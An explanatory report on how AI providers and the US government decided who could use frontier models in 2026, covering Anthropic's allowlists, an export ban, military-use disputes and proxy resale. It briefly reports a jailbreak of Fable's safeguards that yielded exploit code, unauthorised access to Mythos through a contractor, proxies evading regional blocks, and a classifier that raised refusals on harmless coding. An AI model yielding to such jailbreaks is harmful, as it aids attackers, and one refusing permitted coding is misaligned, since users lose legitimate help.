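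This criterion selects organisations mainly by how much they need the model, and leaves the security requirements to address whether they can be trusted with it. Under the rule of comparison, it ranks the users with the highest L first. That seems a sensible way to fill a short list, but a small penetration-testing firm would rank low however honest it was.

The list was also far smaller than the need. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing had reached 0.1% of them. It had added 150 members in two months, and at that pace admitting the rest would take more than two centuries. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and most defenders would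 still be waiting for access by then. Anthropic planned to reach them by building safeguards good enough for a public release and by taking applications through a separate programme.

Organisations joined Glasswing by invitation, so those that wanted to join had to get Anthropic's attention. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview.

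Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the US government was worried about Mythos going to partners that Anthropic had approved but that the government considered too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications provider. The strictness of an allowlist depends on the test used to approve organisations, and the government's test for ties to China was evidently stricter than Anthropic's.

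### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but Fable has much stronger safeguards. When Fable's classifiers block a request that looks like dangerous cyber work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

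As a result, people who aren't on the list lose much less than they would if Anthropic withheld the model from everyone. Anthropic's page for the current version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports that Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%. A researcher whose requests resemble that test therefore loses almost nothing by using Fable.

A security researcher gives up far more. Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software weaknesses, while Opus 4.8 scored 40%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A defender whose request Fable blocks gets Opus 4.8 at best. The burden of the allowlist therefore falls largely on people who would have used the withheld capability for protection.

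In August Anthropic extended the capability without extending the list in the same way, by putting Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for weaknesses. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that the product was in public beta for Claude Enterprise customers. A customer who gets only scan results presumably has fewer opportunities for misuse than one who can ask Mythos for anything. But a scan doesn't show whether the customer plans to fix a weakness or exploit it, and a lot of the code that attackers care about is public.

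### From invitation to application

Anthropic already took applications through its Cyber Verification Program. Until October 2026 the programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). On 6 October it expanded to three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members are moving to the Specialized Access tier.

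The programme is open to anyone with an ordinary paid account, so the penetration tester with five employees can apply. Approved users get advanced cyber capabilities and fewer blocked requests. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens, down from $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the same prices for Fable 5.2, so Anthropic is using approval rather than price to limit who gets the less restricted version.

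Anthropic's list for biology came later. In June the company planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. This works like a list of capabilities, since a virologist has no obvious need for help with exploits. R&D World reported that by September Anthropic had begun giving selected US organisations access to Mythos through an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Anthropic's current page says that life sciences researchers can apply.

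OpenAI took applications for its cyber programme well before Anthropic's October expansion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic's programme after enrolling in OpenAI's and finding the two similar. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, gives much narrower approvals than a list that admits whole companies.

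| List | Who can get on it | What members get | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Invited organisations whose code many people depend on | Mythos models for defensive work | About 200 members by June; now moving into the Cyber Verification Program |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals with a paid account who apply | Advanced cyber capabilities and fewer blocked requests | Three tiers, covering Mythos 5.2 |
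| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Advanced biology capabilities | By invitation in September, by application since |
| Daybreak | Security researchers and organisations that apply | More permissive cyber models | Approval tied to a person or service, project and model |

A provider can also use an allowlist for only the first days or weeks of a release. According to its launch announcement, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so Astra had a temporary allowlist for the model and a lasting one for its most dangerous capabilities. Business Today reported that Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

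A temporary allowlist burdens legitimate users less than a standing one, but both give those on the list a head start. This helps defenders most when attackers don't yet have a similar model.

### The ban of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's report. Lutnick cited laws against exporting civilian technology that a foreign military's intelligence service could use, but didn't explain why these two models needed restricting.

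The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time, and the company switched off both models for everyone that night. Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

To apply the order selectively, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship, residence status and current location, so a passport check would not have been enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export law treats lawful permanent residents of the United States like citizens. A French engineer with a US green card was therefore not a foreign person, despite her French passport. Because the letter also covered every destination abroad, an American on a business trip to Paris may have needed a licence.

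Anthropic and the administration gave different accounts of what led to the order. Both accounts began with researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported the administration's view that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) and that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously.

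If Anthropic's tests are right, H was close to zero for this method, because a misuser could have done the same with other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. The government may also have worried more about what a better method might produce than about what this one had already produced.

Nationality was a poor basis for restricting access. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and the order as written did not restrict Americans in the United States. The order might have kept out foreign intelligence officers who used their real identities, but few of them would have done so.

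Lawyers also questioned whether the government had the power to do this. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology can count as exporting it to their home country, a "deemed export". But people who use Fable receive only its answers, not the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

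The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers a possible reply from Commerce, that access might amount to receiving the technology because customers can use a model's answers for distillation. The essay finds this hard to reconcile with the rules for ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export.

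No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore take the same approach to another model, whose provider would again have to choose between obeying at once and fighting an order that carries criminal penalties.

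### The list of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and senior executives joined the talks. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to the letter. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance of the model reaching someone it shouldn't, and found the safeguards appropriate for these partners. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in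 place.

Under the annex, Anthropic needed to know only which organisation an account belonged to, which it could check. Two weeks earlier, it had needed to know each person's status. A foreign engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 because her employer had been approved. The wording Axios quotes makes no exception for any nationality, so it would cover even a Chinese citizen at a listed company. The government was in effect trusting each company to control its own staff.

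Organisations that weren't on the list had to wait, including some that Anthropic had already vetted. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for more Glasswing partners, both domestic and international. The order as written didn't bar Americans in the United States from using the model, but Anthropic restored it only for the approved organisations, so Americans outside them still had no access.

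The annex was quicker to set up than the Verified End-User programme but gave organisations much less certainty. The export programme has published criteria and a public list, and Commerce gave the two Korean companies four months' notice when it removed their factories. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies the government had selected for the annex. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a hospital or power company that built its defences around Mythos 5 could have lost access overnight, even if it and Anthropic had both followed every rule.

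### The end of the controls

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter said this was because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

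Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Mythos 5 stayed limited even though the export order no longer required it. Anthropic had kept the model to a small group before the order and continued to coordinate any expansion with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the government's list mirrored Anthropic's strategy from earlier in the year.

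As part of restoring access to everyone, Anthropic had also trained a new classifier for Fable. It blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but legitimate programmers also got more refusals than before during harmless coding and debugging.

The ban is good evidence that a rule based on something a provider can't check may exclude everyone. Anthropic said so directly, and nothing else changed in the few hours between the letter's arrival and the shutdown. For the organisations on the list, the evidence that it restored their access is nearly as direct, because the letter exempted them by name.

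It is much harder to say why the government became willing to restore access. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic negotiated with officials, improved its safeguards and promised closer cooperation, so comparing the two dates can't isolate the effect of the list. The order in which the models returned is a useful clue, though. Mythos 5 came back first, even though it lacked many of Fable's safeguards and was more dangerous in the wrong hands. A better classifier for Fable doesn't explain that well. The government was probably more comfortable letting 100 known organisations use a powerful model than letting hundreds of millions of strangers use a more restricted one.

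It is unknown whether the list stopped any misusers. It operated as an exemption from the export controls for only four days, and neither the government nor Anthropic has published a count of misusers before or after. Even if there was no misuse in those four days, that would be weak evidence of what an approved company's employees might do in a year.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the same day as the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. It had shown the model to the government beforehand and limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI described the recipients as "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", but Semafor and Bloomberg reported that the government had approved them. Approval would give the government more control over access than simply receiving the names, because it could refuse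 a partner.

OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step towards broader availability, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite "optimal". The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

The public had never had GPT-5.6, so nobody lost a model they had already built into their work. Fable's customers lost access to a model that some of them had come to depend on within three days of its release. A provider that expects a government to object can avoid that kind of disruption by starting with an allowlist and widening it. But every legitimate user outside the list then has to wait, even if the government would have raised no objection. Users outside the GPT-5.6 list waited less than two weeks, but only because the government agreed to a wider release.

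## Legitimate civilian and military users

Whether someone left off a list is a legitimate user depends on who is judging. The provider decides through its terms, its government can overrule it, and the user's own government may disagree with both. The first three rows of the table show hypothetical users under real rules.

| User | Provider's terms | US government | User's own government |
|---|---|---|---|
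| A German engineer at a US bank who wanted Fable 5 on 13 June 2026 | Allowed | Barred without a licence | No known objection |
| An engineer at a European carmaker with a Chinese majority owner who wants Claude | Barred | No rule against it | No known objection |
| A US agency that wants Claude for lawful surveillance that Anthropic considers mass surveillance of Americans | Barred | Allowed | Same government |
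| The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign | Barred | A crime | Sponsored it, according to Anthropic |

The espionage group shows why a user's own government can't be the only judge of whether that user is legitimate. The other two judges also have interests in the outcome, since a provider loses revenue when it refuses users and a government may want an advantage over other countries.

Counting wrongful exclusions requires a consistent standard of legitimacy. A workable one for civilians is that their use is lawful where they are and within the provider's terms, leaving aside the access restriction under examination. Without that exception, everyone a rule barred would count as illegitimate, so no exclusion could be wrongful. Both engineers are legitimate users by this standard. It doesn't work for the surveillance agency, because the terms themselves are in dispute in that case.

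In October 2026, Anthropic was pitching members of Congress a draft bill that would give courts a role in halting AI models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other department could suspend a model. If Anthropic was right that other models could do what the June jailbreak made possible, that jailbreak probably wouldn't have met the threshold. The reported bill also wouldn't settle which customers may use a model that stays available.

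### Foreign employees

A denylist by nationality can block one person and not another who does the same job. Under the June order, an American engineer in New York could lawfully use Fable 5, but a Canadian colleague in the same office who had no green card could not.

These people fared better under the list of approved organisations that followed the denylist. The approved list covered foreign employees too, so the Canadian could use Mythos 5 if her employer was on it and otherwise had to wait along with her American colleagues.

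The same problem could return with another model. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) notes that the June settlement covered only the two Anthropic models. It also cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order.

They want the government to publish a framework for vetting foreign staff by risk. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help build a chemical weapon may see export-controlled information in its answers, while a colleague who uses a released model to write help pages is much less likely to. Vetting by role would therefore let most foreign staff keep working. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the June order already listed personnel vetting as something agencies could help AI companies with. This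 seems practical for a company that knows the work of its few thousand employees, but it would not help with hundreds of millions of people the company doesn't know.

### Cyber defenders in allied countries

Defenders outside the United States lost access under the denylist and did not regain it under the allowlist. Neither list took account of Anthropic's own vetting of its foreign partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days because of the export order. The organisations approved on 26 June were all American.

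One of those partners may have helped bring about the ban. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* reported that the government acted after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to that partner, a South Korean telecommunications company with suspected ties to China. Amazon and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had separately raised concerns about jailbreaks. If the report is right, the government could have addressed its concern about the Korean company by denying access to that company alone. The ban on all foreigners also excluded every other allied defender, although officials may have thought the jailbreak concerns called for a broader response.

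Chatham House argues that such bans also make the United States less safe. They keep out foreign AI safety institutes, which test models and share their findings, and they weaken the cooperation countries would need in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash involving AI. This is plausible, since an attack on a bank in Frankfurt can cause damage in New York. How much testing the institutes lost in less than three weeks is unknown.

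At their June summit, the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. The scheme would presumably cover many defenders in allied countries, but those in Brazil or Kenya would still be excluded. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without.

### Small companies and independent researchers

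Small firms mostly miss out on access because nobody considers them. Project Glasswing invited organisations whose code many people depend on, and the government's June list included many Fortune 500 companies, according to a Reuters report cited by Mint. A security firm with five employees would have appeared on neither list unless someone had nominated it. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June ban, regained access only when the general public did.

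Applications help, but a sole trader has to do roughly as much work as a bank to complete one. If an application takes 20 hours, that is little extra work for a bank's compliance department, but a freelance tester gives up half a week's income before she knows whether she'll be given access.

Independent evaluators may need a version of a model with fewer safeguards, because those who test only the public version learn how well the safeguards work but much less about what the model could do without them. Louise Marie Hurel writes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. But there is no agreed definition of "sufficient" access. The EU's code of practice for AI models calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and some security researchers who have been given access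 don't understand what kind they have.

An evaluator can therefore be on the allowlist and still be unable to evaluate the model. A provider that keeps the allowlist also chooses its own evaluators, and has a reason to leave out the most critical ones.

### People without accepted documents

Either kind of list can exclude people who lack identity documents, since a denylist may also rely on identity checks to keep banned users out. OpenAI accepts residence permits as well as passports, which helps many migrants. But a refugee who has lost her passport and is still waiting for a permit may have no document to submit.

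The recorded complaints mostly come from people who have the required documents but fail the check, or who refuse to hand them over, like the developer on Google's forum who objected to proving his age. People without the documents are probably less likely to post about it, so forum posts are weak evidence of how many there are.

A nationality rule would exclude many more people, including Americans who have a driving licence but no proof of citizenship. An allowlist of organisations can be less restrictive, because a university can give a refugee it has enrolled access through its own account, but it doesn't help people who don't belong to an organisation.

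### The argument over staged access

In a RUSI commentary, Hurel accepts that providers can reasonably vet experts and offer them different versions of a model. She objects to how companies and governments now decide who gets what, and expects this to have three harmful effects.

The first problem Hurel identifies is fragmentation, as each company sets its own tiers and governments add their own conditions. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the US government early access to models above a certain threshold. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't see which models qualify or why. The EU's AI Office can also require access to models, but it does so under a published law. Hurel asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what someone who is denied access can do about it.

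She argues that exclusion pushes other countries towards open-weight models and models of their own. Many open-weight models are Chinese, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If she is right, a restriction meant to keep control of American AI could leave American companies with control over fewer users.

She uses "capture" to mean that governments can shape what a company offers. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone, and official status as a trusted partner may be worth a lot of money. A company that the government has just named a security risk cannot easily refuse a nominally voluntary request.

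The main reply, which is also the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, is that a staged release protects defenders first. Many organizations outside the allowlist also benefit. For example, when an approved company fixes a flaw in a web browser, an unlisted hospital in Lyon gets the fix with its next update.

This reply is convincing for software that many people share, but much weaker for the hospital's own booking system and network settings, which no company on an American list will check. It also supports choosing people by what they defend, which gives no reason to exclude a European who maintains software that Americans use. It doesn't require secret criteria either. Publishing them might help some misusers prepare a false application, but a record of maintaining a widely used program is hard to fake.

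Chatham House adds that restricting a model just before release doesn't slow AI development, and that tighter controls won't fully stop capabilities from spreading. Both points may be true and still be weak objections to a staged release, which only has to give defenders some time. Chatham House's complaint about volatility is harder to answer, because defenders can't plan around rules that change three times in three weeks, as they did in June.

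### Government versions and classified networks

Knowing exactly who a military customer is may not settle whether a provider should serve them, or how. A civilian agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had a mild form of this problem in 2025. Its identity was never in doubt, but it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which was wrong for its work and refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to provide suitable access, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

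Armed forces and intelligence agencies often get a separate version of a model. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms allowed work that the commercial terms restrict, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Defence contractors also built Claude into products for the government or used it to make them.

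The government vets the provider first. The Pentagon spent 18 months checking Anthropic before clearing it to support top-secret projects. Claude separately passed the security reviews that US agencies require of cloud services. When Anthropic delivers a new model, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it themselves before approving it for use.

After delivery, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and this monitoring can't block anything. Anthropic knows who the customer is but can't see what it does with the model, which is often the reverse of a provider's position with an ordinary customer. The Pentagon does any monitoring itself. Anthropic's limits on use are promises in a contract, and its only remaining power is to decline to supply the next model.

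### The dispute over military use

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be legal even though lawmakers had never properly considered it.

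The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits on use.

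The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether lawful use is enough to make a military customer legitimate. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that it can't operate with confidence if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A government is also easier to hold to the law than to each supplier's view of what the law ought to be. Anthropic's best answer is that a company may decline work it thinks its product can't do safely. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have given each side what it said it wanted, though with drawbacks for both.

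### The designation and the lawsuits

On 27 February 2026 the US government in effect put an AI provider on a denylist. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

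Civilian agencies lost access within days, though nobody had accused their staff of misuse. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it.

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had not given the company a proper chance to respond, and had gone beyond what the law on supply-chain risks allows. She noted that on 4 March, after the designation, Michael was still emailing Anthropic about a contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

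In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September, by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

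The two courts were partly concerned with different dangers. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't interfere with a model it has delivered, which is a good reason not to fear that it might switch Claude off during an operation. The appeals court's majority worried about limits that Anthropic might train into a model before delivery. The Pentagon's own tests should catch an obvious refusal but might miss a subtle one. Henderson argued that Anthropic was an unlikely saboteur because it had stated its limits openly.

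Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

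The government still wanted some access to Anthropic's models. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries while the lawsuits continued. Nextgov reported in a June headline that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 amid the same dispute. Other providers could face the same choice as Anthropic, because a national security directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their tools.

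### Allied forces

Much less is public about what allied armed forces can get. NATO reportedly joined Project Glasswing in June, which would have given it a Mythos model for defensive cyber work. US agencies get Claude Gov, a different product, under the agreements described in the California case. It is unclear whether Anthropic or its competitors sell comparable versions to British or French forces.

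Any such access depends on the US government as well as the provider. The June order made no known exception for allies, and RUSI's commentary concludes that allied users can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the United States so chooses. This is a serious weakness in a military tool, because a force that plans its operations around a model needs it most in a crisis, when the US government may be most inclined to restrict it.

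A group of companies including the defence firms BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. A model trained and run in Britain would be harder for the US government to cut off, but it would have to be good enough to replace American models.

### Organisations with civilian and military work

Many organisations do both civilian and military work. An aerospace company may build airliners and fighter jets, and a university may have a cancer laboratory and a Pentagon-funded robotics laboratory. A list that names only the organisation has to treat all of its work alike.

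Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 500 of them on military projects, and a provider wants to keep its model out of military work. Putting the company on a denylist would block the 9,500 civilian users along with those 500, while putting it on an allowlist would admit all 10,000. To admit only the civilian users, the provider has to specify the purpose of use as well as the company, whichever list it uses.

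Hegseth's announcement is an example of a denylist entry that was far too broad. It barred any contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, it would have covered a university with one Pentagon contract, including its historians and medical students. Judge Lin held that the law gave Hegseth no power to order such a boycott.

By then the government had retreated to something closer to a rule about what Claude was used for. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could go on using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, although the Pentagon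 could separately tell them not to. The designation that the Washington court upheld lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of all contractors' work for it, so it could bar work that the other designation allows.

If the allowlist of 26 June went wrong, it did so in the opposite direction. Commerce Secretary Lutnick approved "certain trusted partners" (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*), which Anthropic described as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Accounts of the letter mention organisations and their employees but no limits on which projects could use the model. A company on the list that had a weapons division could presumably have used Mythos 5 in that division too, subject to Anthropic's terms. The US government may have been content with that, but a provider that objects to weapons work would not be.

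OpenAI's Daybreak programme comes closer to specifying the purpose, since each approval covers a particular project. A university could similarly open separate accounts for its cancer and robotics laboratories. That would work fairly well while the two groups have different staff and files, but it would fail when a researcher works in both or when someone reuses the results for another purpose. For example, civilian engineers might use Claude to write a route planner for flood rescue, which the robotics laboratory later adapts for military convoys. Every request to Claude would still have come from the right account for a permitted purpose.

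## Resellers, proxies and shared accounts

A provider can approve an account and its purpose without knowing who is writing the requests. Someone else may be using the account through an intermediary, with the provider's permission or without its knowledge. Whether an allowlist or denylist can stop that person depends on how much the provider can learn about them, which varies widely between channels.

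| Channel | Who holds the account | What the provider can know about the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform or aggregator with a contract | The platform's customer | Whatever the platform records and agrees to share |
| Product built on the model | The product's developer | Often only a label, unless the developer checks identities |
| Approved customer who shares access | The approved customer | Very little, unless the use looks out of character |
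| Unauthorised proxy | The proxy's operator, or someone whose name it uses | Almost nothing, because requests appear to come from the proxy |
| Stolen account | The real owner | The owner's identity, which is the wrong one |

### Platforms and products under contract

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes documented resale channels, such as Microsoft's Azure or OpenRouter, from "shadow APIs". On a documented channel, the seller is a publicly identifiable company that discloses where its models come from and serves only the regions the provider allows. The operator of a shadow API sells access through its own credentials, does not disclose its source and serves restricted regions.

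A provider can write its denylist into its contract with a cloud platform, but the platform then has to recognise the customers on it. That is hard when the customer is a new company with genuine documents. According to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, Chinese resellers have registered shell companies abroad, some in the United States, and used them to get corporate contracts with Anthropic or AWS. The claim is third-hand, since DT Next took it from a South Korean report on an article in The Information. If the claim is true, such shell companies could also get onto an allowlist that checks only whether a company is registered. A reviewer who asked what the company did would be more likely to catch them.

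A denylist can name the developer of a product but not the people who use it. Suppose a software firm has 10,000 users and three of them misuse the model. Closing the firm's account would also shut out the 9,997 legitimate users, so the provider would much rather have the firm remove the three. The firm has a strong reason to cooperate because its whole business depends on the account, but it can only remove people it can identify. An allowlist of developers leaves the provider just as dependent on the firm to remove misusers.

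One advantage of products over raw API access is that many of them do only one thing. An assistant that summarises insurance claims is probably of little use to someone who wants to write exploits. The provider can therefore tolerate more uncertainty about who uses a narrow product than about who uses the API.

### Approved customers and contractors

Under an allowlist, the provider at least knows which organisation is responsible for an account. It relies on that organisation, and on its own suppliers, to keep other people out.

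In April 2026, a few outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they belonged to a private online chat group and that one of them worked for a contractor. According to The Next Web, they kept using the model regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that the access went any further. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

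Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing with some care, but this leak seems to have come through one of its suppliers, which a customer list doesn't cover. The case is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's contractors than about its approved customers. Even so, a group of curious hobbyists got into a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests that it hadn't found the intruders itself. The hobbyists demonstrated their access to Bloomberg, which a spy would be very unlikely to do.

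The risk of a leak grows with the number of approved organisations. If each had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others, a list of 50 would have about a 39% chance of at least one leak, and a list of 200 about 87%. The 1% is invented, and the calculation ignores the size of a leak, which might let in five people or five thousand. But a provider that keeps adding organisations should expect a leak eventually and plan how to detect it.

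Resold or shared access is easier to notice when the allowlist is short. Ten analysts could spend a full working day every month on each of 200 organisations, but no provider could review the millions of accounts on an ordinary service that closely. Organisations on the list also have more to lose. A bank that lends out its access could lose a tool that its competitors keep, while someone who sells access from a throwaway account loses only the account.

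The bank's fear of losing access may not restrain its employees, though. An employee who lends a login to a friend, or sells it, gets the benefit while the bank bears most of the punishment. The provider can threaten the bank, but it has to rely on the bank to discipline the employee.

### The proxy market

Most of the public evidence on unauthorised proxies concerns people in China who use American models, especially Claude. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a trade in what Chinese developers call "transfer stations", servers abroad that pass a customer's requests to the provider and return the answers, often for as little as 10% of the official price. She mainly argues that professors, students, tech workers, independent developers and hobbyists make up a much larger market than the Chinese laboratories, and that the White House and Anthropic are wrong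 to describe the trade as a tool of a few laboratories.

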